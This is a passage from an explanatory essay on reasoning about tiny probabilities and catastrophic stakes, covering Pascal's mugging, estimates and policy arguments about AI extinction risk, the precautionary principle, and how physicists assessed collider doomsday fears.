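Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is hard to find a rule that refuses the mugger but still allows people to insure their houses. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance by only 0.1%, so you keep accepting. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

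There are only three options. You can be timid and refuse some swap no matter how large the payoff. You can be reckless and accept every swap. Or you can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Few people want to deny that, so most of the proposed remedies are forms of timidity.

One response is to put a bound on utility, as Weitzman's cap λ does. Near the bound, more happy years add almost nothing, so the devil's offers stop being attractive. But suppose 10 billion happy years would take you very close to the bound. You could then prefer a coin toss that gives 10 billion happy years on heads to one that gives 10^80, because the second brings one extra second of misery on tails. Beckstead and Thomas find a bound on badness even harder to accept. Further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad, and someone who thought they did would take extreme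 gambles once things were bad enough. A limit on how many people can die, by contrast, is a fact about the population and requires no view about value.

Another remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this rule, which he calls Nicolausian discounting after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. But anyone can make an outcome improbable by describing it in enough detail. A 50% chance of ten happy years consists of countless slightly different lives, each with a probability below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule so that it neglects the extreme ends of a distribution, except to break ties. Even then, a chance of 10^80 lives just below the threshold counts for less than a chance of one life just above it.

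The repaired rule also discards the outcomes that fat-tail arguments are about. With the population capped at 8 billion, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 removes about 5% of the expected deaths when the exponent is 1.5, but about 94% when it is 0.5 and extreme outcomes matter much more.

Monton argues that we live only once, and too briefly for long shots to average out. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) replies that in moral matters many people are making decisions, so the long shots average out across all of them. That reply works for separate bets but not for human extinction, where everyone is betting on the same event. A threshold may also achieve less than its supporters hope. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, discounting small probabilities protects us from the mugger without defeating the case for giving priority to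 the far future.

We can also try to cancel a possibility against its opposite. Yudkowsky thinks this deals with Pascal's original wager on God, because for every god who rewards believers we can imagine one who rewards only atheists, and the infinite stakes are all the same size. When the stakes are finite, the two possibilities cancel only if their probabilities match almost perfectly. Bostrom's Pascal should still pay if he is more likely to get the prize by paying than by refusing, even if the difference is as little as one part in 10^18, and nobody can judge probabilities that finely.

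A commenter under Yudkowsky's post says that typing a random string of letters might also cause countless deaths in some outer world, but there is no reason to think it more likely to kill people than to save them. Another replies that the mugger did say what he would do, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The possible deaths and the possible lives saved thus cancel out when there is no evidence on either side, which is what the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's symmetry tests are meant to check. With even the slightest evidence for one side, they no longer cancel out, and the problem posed by the mugger returns.

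Wilkinson accepts the conclusion, which he calls fanaticism, that for any modest good that is certain, some large enough good is better even at a tiny probability. He argues that our intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one experiment, for example, many people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This is a good reason to take a 1% risk seriously, but a weaker reason to take seriously a chance of one in 10 quadrillion, for which nobody has trained intuitions. Beckstead and Thomas add that reckless people will also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to every finite good.

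Since every remedy is expensive, an argument is much better off if it doesn't need one. It doesn't if the probability is large enough.

### Is the risk from AI Pascalian?

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 post, complains that "Pascal's mugging" has come to mean any argument with a low probability and a huge stake. That definition would include the ordinary argument for buying fire insurance.

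The word is also ambiguous because the tiny probability could be the chance that AI kills everyone or the chance that one person's donation prevents it. Suppose a $10 billion safety programme would cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. A donation of $1,000 pays for a ten-millionth of the programme, so we might credit the donor with a 1-in-10-billion chance of preventing extinction. That chance looks Pascalian, but the programme as a whole doesn't. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry compares such causes to ordinary long shots such as voting, where each vote is very unlikely to change the result but the votes together decide it.

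*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a harder case. A stranger in a pub asks Pascal to buy him a pint, arguing that any everyday action has an infinitesimal chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. The comparison with voting helps here too, because ten million donations would pay for the programme, whereas nobody has reason to think that ten million pints would make humanity safer.

A survey and a forecasting tournament have produced estimates of the chance of the catastrophe itself. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) cites a survey by Grace and colleagues, published in 2024, of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10%. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament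 in which AI experts and superforecasters, people trained in forecasting, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group, late 2022 | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The survey and the tournament are not directly comparable. Existential risk usually includes a permanent collapse that some people survive, as well as extinction, so it should be at least as likely as extinction over the same period. The survey and the tournament also predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, and respondents may have changed their minds since.

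Even so, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about 38 trillion times the probability Pascal gives the mugger. With 8 billion people alive, it implies about 30 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. If these estimates are at all informative, the argument for taking AI risk seriously isn't Pascalian. It becomes Pascalian when someone who can't defend the 0.38% argues that any probability above zero would be enough because so much is at stake.

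### Can the estimates bear any weight?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that they can't. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify a probability. Past cases don't help, because nothing sufficiently like extinction through AI has happened. There is also no theory from which to derive a number. Forecasters are left with their own judgement, and in the tournament the AI experts' 75th percentile was at least 100 times the superforecasters' 25th. Few participants changed their minds, although they had months and a financial incentive to persuade each other.

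A good track record doesn't show whose estimates of tiny risks to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is equally good except that he never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the perfect forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

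These are good reasons not to treat 3% as a measurement. But, like Cowen's agnosticism, they don't show that the risk is small, and a government that ignores the risk is relying on a low number that nobody can justify either. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the two sides don't have the same burden of proof. A state that limits people's freedom, such as by restricting the release of open AI models, owes those people reasons they could accept. This argument is persuasive when applied to bans, but much less so when applied to research grants.

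Another reply is that our reasoning is fallible. Anyone who puts the risk at one in a billion has to be almost certain that the reasoning behind that figure contains no mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves quote Bostrom's remark that the chance of such mistakes often dominates in low-probability, high-consequence risks. Very low estimates do need a lot of support, but fallibility alone would raise the probability of every strange story. Bostrom's mugger makes the same argument to Pascal, reminding him that "we are all fallible" before asking him for a probability. Someone who wants to keep AI at 1% and the mugger near zero therefore needs evidence about AI.

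Narayanan and Kapoor do accept probabilities for asteroid strikes. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and the relationship between size and frequency lets them estimate how often much larger ones happen. The forecasts about AI lack a tail estimated from data in this way.

### Spending without a fat tail

In a 2025 paper, the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers a single possible loss, everyone's death, with a single probability, so his argument doesn't need a fat tail. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger lies within the next two decades, spending around 5% of GDP a year could be reasonable, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk.

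His model makes this more precise. Its main assumptions are:

- Without any spending, there is a one-time 1% chance of extinction at the end of a ten-year period.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption per person.
- Relative risk aversion is 2, and future generations count for nothing.

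On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP each year of the decade on reducing the risk. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the figure is 8.3%. When Jones drew the parameters at random, with an initial risk between zero and 2%, the average was still above 8%. For comparison, he says that Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

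Lowering the risk in Jones's model tests whether the argument is Pascalian. At a risk of 0.38%, the superforecasters' median, his equation gives optimal spending of about 5% of GDP, although their forecast ran to 2100 and his risk falls within a decade. Below about 0.24%, optimal spending is zero, because even the first dollar reduces the risk by too little to be worth spending. People in this model would ignore Pascal's mugger without a special rule for tiny probabilities. They care only about their own lives, so the mugger can't raise the stakes by making a bigger claim. Giving weight to future generations would lower the threshold, and enough weight would bring the Pascalian problem back.

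The same kind of analysis can also favour taking risks. In slides from November 2025, Jones asks how large a one-time risk of human extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. With logarithmic utility, which implies a relative risk aversion of 1, the answer is 33%. With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, it is 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even people with a risk aversion of 3 would accept a risk of about 25%.

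The weakest part of the spending model is its assumption about how much risk spending can remove. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is, and this assumption is largely a guess. If the first safety projects are unusually cheap and useful, some spending makes sense well below the 0.24% threshold. But if spending a full year's GDP would remove less than about 1.7% of the removable risk, the right amount to spend is zero even when the chance of extinction is 10%.

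## Does precaution under uncertainty forbid every innovation?

Jones's model requires a probability of extinction and an estimate of how much spending can reduce it. Regulators assessing a new chemical or drug often have neither, and many turn instead to the precautionary principle, or "better safe than sorry". According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, the principle appears in a growing body of European and national law. Whether it forbids every innovation depends on the version.

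### Weak and strong versions

The standard weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, from a 1992 United Nations conference. It says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government can still decline to act because a measure would cost too much or achieve too little.

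The best-known strong version of the precautionary principle comes from the 1998 Wingspread conference, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met to define it. Their statement, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The threatened harm need not be serious or irreversible.

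The size of that burden depends on how much proof regulators want. Suppose 3,000 people eat a new food colouring for a year and none of them falls ill. We can then be 95% confident that the colouring harms fewer than about 1 in 1,000 people a year. If 300 million people eat it, as many as 300,000 a year could still fall ill. To lower that limit to 300, the manufacturer would need a trial of three million people in which nobody fell ill. No trial could lower it to zero, so a regulator who demands proof of complete safety can never approve anything.

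The fat-tail argument requires a principle about as strong as Wingspread's, but only for near-total harm. The Rio version would show only that a lack of knowledge doesn't justify ignoring the danger.

### Bans are risky too

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts the weak version and attacks the strong one. He objects mainly that the strong version gives no guidance, because it forbids every course of action, including inaction. Long safety tests protect patients from bad drugs, but people die while they wait for good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal. The substitutes for asbestos also carry risks.

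Sunstein's most detailed example is a proposal to lower the American limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. The change would cost more than $200 million a year and might save anywhere from six to more than a hundred lives a year. But expensive rules make people poorer, and poorer people tend to die sooner. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one death range from $7 million to $50 million, though Sunstein notes that they are disputed. At those rates, the rule could also cause between four and about 30 deaths a year. Higher water bills might also drive some households to private wells, which contain more arsenic. A principle that forbids every possible harm would therefore rule out both adopting the new limit and keeping the old one.

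Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems workable because people notice only some of the risks. They mind losses from a new technology more than missing out on its benefits, and they tend to assume that nature is benign.

He is slightly unfair to the Wingspread statement, because he leaves out the requirement at its end to examine all the alternatives, including no action. A regulator who did this properly would notice the coal and the private wells. But she would then decide by comparing risks, and the burden of proof would matter much less than the statement suggests.

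In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson raised a related objection to a "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe is enough to require a remedy, such as a ban. The principle has the same fault as Pascal's wager, where imagined gods cancel one another out. For every catastrophe that a technology might cause, we can imagine one that banning it might cause. Suppose one person fears that a new fertiliser will turn soil bacteria against all plant life, and another fears that without the fertiliser a famine will start a nuclear war. If possibility is enough, we must both ban the fertiliser and allow it. Adding a condition that the remedy must not risk a catastrophe itself would rule out every remedy.

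One obvious response is to require more than the possibility of catastrophe. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem quotes a version of the principle that applies only if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism for the catastrophe. This would exclude the murderous bacteria, but it wouldn't answer Sunstein's objection, because coal smoke and untreated diseases kill people by well-understood mechanisms.

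### Repairing the principle

A sensible precautionary principle should be able to treat different innovations differently. One innovation might be a new chemical for softening plastic that is slightly cheaper than the existing one but breaks down so slowly that it would build up in water and in people. Another might be a new drug for a cancer that kills most patients within a year and has no other treatment.

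The philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from maximin, the rule that we should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. As a general rule it is far too timid. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, maximin picks the first, giving up a chance of 15 to avoid losing a single unit. Following John Rawls, Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
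- People care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The plastic softener could meet all four conditions. If chemists know that similar compounds accumulate and do harm, the threat is realistic, and a small saving is not worth the risk of lasting contamination. The cancer drug fails the second condition, because the guaranteed minimum is death within the year and patients care a great deal about doing better. So Gardiner's principle does not forbid every innovation, but this is partly because it does not apply to the innovations people most want.

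Minimax regret, like maximin, has defenders who consider it precautionary, but the two rules can lead to opposite choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of Hansson's in which a lake is dying and adding iron acetate might save it. The iron would harm animals that drink from the lake, a loss of 5, while the death of the lake would be a loss of 12. Maximin favors leaving the lake alone, because adding iron to a lake that dies anyway would mean a loss of 17. Minimax regret compares each choice with the best one could have done. Adding iron could lose at most 5 more than necessary, while doing nothing could lose 7 more, so minimax regret favors adding it.

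Daniel Steel, who wrote a book on the principle in 2014, answers Sunstein by requiring that any version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also condemn it. Among the precautions that pass, we should prefer the less costly ones. The rule "prevent anything that might plausibly kill people" condemns the cancer drug, but it also condemns banning the drug, so it can't justify a ban. It could justify a trial on a few hundred patients before general sale. Banning the new softener passes as long as the existing softener is safe. If the existing one is a suspected carcinogen, the regulator has to compare the two.

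Sunstein's 2002 article suggests a reformed precautionary principle that pays careful attention to unlikely catastrophes and weighs all the risks. He later developed this into a principle for catastrophic harm. It lets regulators take special measures against a catastrophic worst case even when they can't reliably estimate its probability, but they must count the costs and new risks of those measures. The principle doesn't cover the cancer drug, because a bad drug mainly harms the patients who take it and doctors can stop prescribing it. It covers the softener only if the contamination could be catastrophic.

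None of these repairs forbids every innovation. But to apply them, a regulator needs to know what the alternatives are, how much people want the benefits, and whether the threat is realistic. A missing track record can't supply any of that. (Taleb and colleagues restrict the principle in another way, by confining it to harms that could ruin a whole system.)

### How many alarms were false?

If precaution forbids too much, history should contain many regulations against dangers that turned out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner looked for such regulations in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They collected 88 cases that someone had alleged were false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence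 that the risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine |
| The critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Besides saccharin, the false alarms were food irradiation, a corn disease in 1971 and the American swine flu scare of 1976. In the swine flu scare, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country against a pandemic that never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine before the government suspended the programme because of reports of a rare nerve disease.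 By mid-December, 107 cases and six deaths had been reported.

Even so, Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was clearly wrong at the time. The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 people, so even a 1% chance of another like it meant 700 expected deaths. But one adviser had suggested the more cautious option of making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic.

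In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) complained that an earlier version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as real. The 2013 list makes his complaint plausible, since it places monosodium glutamate among the real risks, alongside asbestos in schools. Hansen and Tickner admit that the sorting is partly subjective. The review also counts unsettled cases against the critics. If half of the 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, there could be as many as 20 false alarms instead of four.

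The definition also excludes alarms that did harm without leading to regulation. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but vaccination in Britain fell anyway. In a commentary published by Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, a critic of the agency's approach, complains that a campaign can't count as a false alarm unless regulators act on it. It also wrongly says that the review lists the MMR vaccine as unsettled. The exclusion is reasonable in a study of over-regulation, but it understates the harm done by false warnings.

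The more basic problem is that most of the 88 cases come from a few works written to expose overreaction, so they are not a sample of precautionary regulations. Hansen and Tickner upheld four of the 88 accusations, but we can infer little from that share about how often regulators are wrong. They conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings, but the agency chose most of the cases in the two *Late lessons* volumes because people had ignored warnings.

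A low rate of false alarms wouldn't show that regulators were doing well. If a disaster would cost 20 times as much as preventing it, prevention is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 5%. At 5%, 19 out of 20 alarms will be false. Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms may be rare because regulators try so hard to avoid them that they miss real dangers.

People who dismiss warnings make a similar mistake in the other direction. In a 2023 debate on AI, the computer scientist Yann LeCun pointed out that people had once feared writing, the printing press and trains. These examples suffer from survivorship bias. We still use these technologies because they turned out to be safe enough, while airships and asbestos insulation, where the warnings were justified, have mostly disappeared. A list of familiar technologies therefore makes past worriers look more foolish than they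 were, and it could never include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to compile it.

### What would delaying AI cost?

Sunstein's objection applies to AI as well. Delaying AI could postpone new medicines and leave people without protection from other dangers, such as a pandemic that AI might have helped to stop. If only careful developers slow down, careless ones may get ahead.

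About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths and that a one-year pause would delay this by a year. Six million more people would then die because of the pause. With eight billion people alive, the pause would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation, not counting future generations. This calculation is rough, because nobody knows with any confidence how many deaths AI would prevent or how much a pause would reduce the chance of extinction.

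People can end a pause but cannot reverse extinction, which is a good reason to give extinction extra weight. However, deaths during a pause are also permanent, and temporary caution can last a long time. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not approve further uses of irradiation until the 1980s.

AI also fits Gardiner's conditions less well than one might expect, because people care a lot about what it could bring. In Jones's analysis, even people who strongly dislike risk would accept a substantial chance of extinction in exchange for AI that accelerates growth and halves death rates. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead interprets Gardiner's second condition as met when an outcome is so bad that no gain could outweigh it. Someone who thinks extinction is that bad can apply the principle to AI, but would have to reject the trade in Jones's model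 however small the risk.

### Should the bar fall as the stakes rise?

Price (2023) proposes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a potential disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms. Emergency rooms already follow his rule. They treat many people with chest pain who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than responding to a false alarm. Price concludes that anyone who wants to dismiss extinction through AI needs a far stronger case than someone who wants us to take it seriously.

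This is right, but it is unclear how low the bar should be. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, and *Challenger* carried seven people. If the acceptable risk fell in proportion as the number of people at risk rose, the limit for eight billion would be about 1 in 100 trillion. Nobody could show that a new chemical, or even a product that seems harmless, is that unlikely to kill everyone. Price's own suggestion is less extreme. He takes commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI. But no manufacturer could prove from data that its plastic softener meets that standard either.

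By itself, then, the rule would again have us take every alarm seriously. Price's further recommendation, to listen when people with relevant expertise warn of a danger, prevents this. Leading AI researchers such as Stuart Russell fear AI, whereas no food scientist fears the pasta. This filter is useful but imperfect, because Price accepts that there are major figures on both sides, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about who chooses to enter the field apply to his experts too.

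How low the bar for an alarm can be also depends on what happens once the alarm clears it. If the alarm leads only to research, a low bar does little harm, since research rarely causes a catastrophe. If it leads to a ban, we have to apply the same low bar to warnings about the ban. If biologists warn that we can't stop an engineered plague without better AI, they are warning of a catastrophe too. Applying Price's rule only to the dangers of going ahead would repeat the mistake that Manson found in the catastrophe principle.

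### The legal case for acting without numbers

Tokson (2024), a law professor, argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* for measures stronger than research. He is answering Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that the state should not restrict people based on risk estimates that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. Governments already regulate in response to climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. This is a good answer to anyone who wants exact probabilities before regulating.

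He also denies that the estimates for AI are made up. Forecasters can divide the catastrophe into steps, look for precedents for each, and multiply the probabilities of the steps to get an overall estimate. AI already beats people at chess and Go, some existing systems behave in ways their designers did not intend, and humans have driven many less capable species to extinction. These precedents make each step more plausible, but they hardly narrow the overall estimate. If each of three steps could have a probability between 10% and 90%, the result could be anything from 0.1% to 73%.

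Tokson's positive argument relies on maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the best worst case. He thinks regulators should follow it when a technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify, and he considers AI a prime example. He supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced AI models. The governor later vetoed it.

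But maximin doesn't support a bill like that. With or without basic safety requirements, the worst case is that AI kills everyone. The bill would at most make this less likely, and maximin ignores how likely an outcome is. It could favour a permanent ban, if a ban were certain to work, but not moderate regulation. To defend the bill, Tokson has to argue that it would reduce the risk by enough to justify its costs, which requires at least a rough probability. He has one from a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the risk at 10% or more.

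He also concedes that impeding an innovation through regulation would be unjustified if policymakers judged that the innovation's benefits probably outweigh its harms. This concession is sensible, but it requires a regulator to estimate what would be lost by delaying AI as well as what AI might destroy, which is the comparison Sunstein asked for.

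## How was the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth assessed?

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. A letter in *Scientific American* raised the fear that it might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he then added, apparently as an afterthought, that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" of making strangelets. He called a strangelet disaster implausible, but the press began discussing RHIC's safety, and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review it. CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, later faced similar fears about its Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

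Critics of fat-tail arguments like to use colliders as their absurd case, so it matters what the physicists did with the warning.

### The three feared events

One fear was vacuum decay. Physicists think empty space can exist in different states, roughly as water can be liquid or solid. If ours is not the most stable state, a violent enough collision might tip a small region into a more stable one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

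Another was the strangelet. Ordinary matter consists of electrons and two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain strange quarks, and nobody knows whether it can be stable. A strangelet is a small lump of it. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the Brookhaven review, list four conditions for a disaster:

- Strange matter is stable in bulk.
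- Very small lumps last long enough to come to rest.
- The collider can produce such lumps.
- The lumps have a negative electric charge.

A negative strangelet would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus. This would make the strangelet positive, so it would capture electrons until it was negative again and could attract another nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that the strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram. It might eventually turn the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positive strangelet would be harmless, because it would surround itself with electrons and behave like an ordinary atom.

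The last fear was that a collision would create a black hole. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that gravity in RHIC's collisions would be 10^22 times too weak to form one, even on assumptions that exaggerate its strength. But in some theories with extra dimensions, gravity is much stronger over tiny distances, so the LHC could make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate within about 10^(−27) seconds. To destroy the Earth, a black hole would have to be stable, move slowly enough for the Earth to hold it, and swallow matter fast enough to do damage before the Sun dies.

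### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with each other and with planets and stars for billions of years. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees used these collisions to argue that colliders could not trigger vacuum decay.

Suppose *N* comparable collisions have already occurred in nature without a disaster. If the chance of disaster per collision were much greater than 1/*N*, we would expect one to have happened. A machine that makes *n* collisions therefore carries a risk of at most about *n*/*N*. Jaffe and colleagues updated the numbers for RHIC, estimating that about 10^47 comparable collisions between iron nuclei have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would make about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so the limit on the risk is 2 × 10^(−36). Gold is rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so the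 limit for collisions between gold nuclei is weaker, about 2 × 10^(−26).

RHIC was new, but the same kind of collisions had already happened in nature. It makes sense to judge RHIC as one more source of such collisions, rather than as a new machine, because the outcome of a collision doesn't depend on whether a machine or an exploding star accelerated the particles. The argument also covers disasters that nobody has thought of, since any that these collisions could cause would have happened in nature too.

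### Fast products and slow ones

But what happens after the collision can differ. When a moving car hits a parked one, the wreckage slides forward, but when two similar cars meet head-on, it stays roughly where it is. A cosmic ray hitting the Moon is like the moving car, so anything it creates flies on at enormous speed, while a collider's beams meet head-on, so their products may be almost at rest.

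This matters for strangelets because they would be fragile. Dar and colleagues estimate that one moving at less than a tenth of the speed of light has a fair chance of surviving collisions with ordinary nuclei, while a much faster one would almost certainly break up. The Moon might have survived only because every strangelet made there broke up before it could stop.

Jaffe and colleagues calculated what the Moon's survival implies about the risk, assuming that at least a few strangelets would emerge slowly enough to survive inside it. The result depends on which collisions can produce strangelets.

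| Collisions assumed to make strangelets | Upper limit on the risk over RHIC's ten years |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at an earlier accelerator's energy | 2 × 10^(−11) |
| Gold on iron, at an earlier accelerator's energy | 2 × 10^(−6) |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 10^(−5) |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 (no limit at all) |

They take the strongest limit most seriously, because most models imply that strangelets are easier to make at lower energies. But we can learn nothing from the Moon if strangelets only emerge at rest relative to the centre of the collision.

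Dar and colleagues closed this gap by considering cosmic rays that occasionally collide head-on in space. Any slow strangelets these collisions produced would drift in the gas that later forms stars. If each collision makes one with probability *p*, a star like the Sun picks up about 10^16 × *p* of them. A strangelet that consumed a star would set off something like a supernova. In a galaxy of 25 billion stars that is 10 billion years old, this would happen about 2.5 × 10^16 × *p* times a year. Such a galaxy has fewer than five supernovae per thousand years, and Dar and colleagues assume that strangelets cause at most half of them. So *p* must be below 10^(−19), which limits the risk over RHIC's ten years to 2 × 10^(−8), or 1 in 50 million.

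This limit also has a loophole. A strangelet that lasts longer than a ten-millionth of a second, but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, would decay harmlessly in space. At RHIC, however, it would have time to stop in the surrounding material and start growing. Kent (2000) examined such loopholes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that no "totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the strangelet risk exists.

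They didn't think they needed one. Fitting data from earlier experiments, they estimated that each additional proton or neutron makes a lump 50 times less likely to form, and each strange quark makes it five times less likely. A negative strangelet with the mass of about 20 protons needs 22 strange quarks, so it would appear about once in 10^46 collisions. They compare making a strangelet in such a hot collision to making an ice cube in a furnace. The loopholes also don't make a disaster more likely. To escape both the lunar and the stellar limits, strangelets would have to emerge only at rest, have a lifetime in the right range, and meet all four of the original conditions. The argument is strong, but it relies on theory, and the public had hoped for evidence from observation.

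### Black holes and dead stars

Physicists at first argued that any black holes a collider produced would be safe because they would evaporate. Some of them then suggested using accelerators to test whether black holes evaporate, and critics reasonably asked how a safety argument could assume the result of that test.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore assumed that such black holes would not evaporate. Most black holes made by a collider or by cosmic rays would start with an electric charge. Matter slows charged particles down, so the Earth would have stopped the lighter black holes made by cosmic rays and the Sun the heavier ones, yet both the Earth and the Sun have survived.

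This leaves black holes that are stable but quickly lose their charge. Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent theory in which that happens, because black holes lose charge through quantum effects much like those that make them evaporate. But a fast neutral black hole would pass straight through the Earth or the Sun, so the survival of the Earth and the Sun is no evidence against this possibility. White dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, are dense enough to stop such a black hole.

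How fast a trapped black hole grows depends on the distance below which gravity becomes unusually strong. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would take longer than the solar system's natural lifetime to become dangerous. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that have in fact lasted a billion years or more. Every possible distance falls into at least one of these ranges. Where something was uncertain, Giddings and Mangano made the pessimistic assumption that black holes grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars.

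CERN's safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), reached the same conclusion about stable black holes. It also found that RHIC's data had strengthened the case against strangelets.

### Would we notice if we had been lucky?

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out a different gap. The Earth's survival is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because everyone who asks how often planets are destroyed lives on one that hasn't been. Even if vacuum decay destroyed the average region of space every 10,000 years, only people in regions that had escaped would be left to study the question.

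Evidence from elsewhere in the universe largely avoids this problem. For example, we could have seen Mars turn into strange matter and survived. Vacuum decay is the exception, because its effects travel at the speed of light and would kill us at the moment we saw them.

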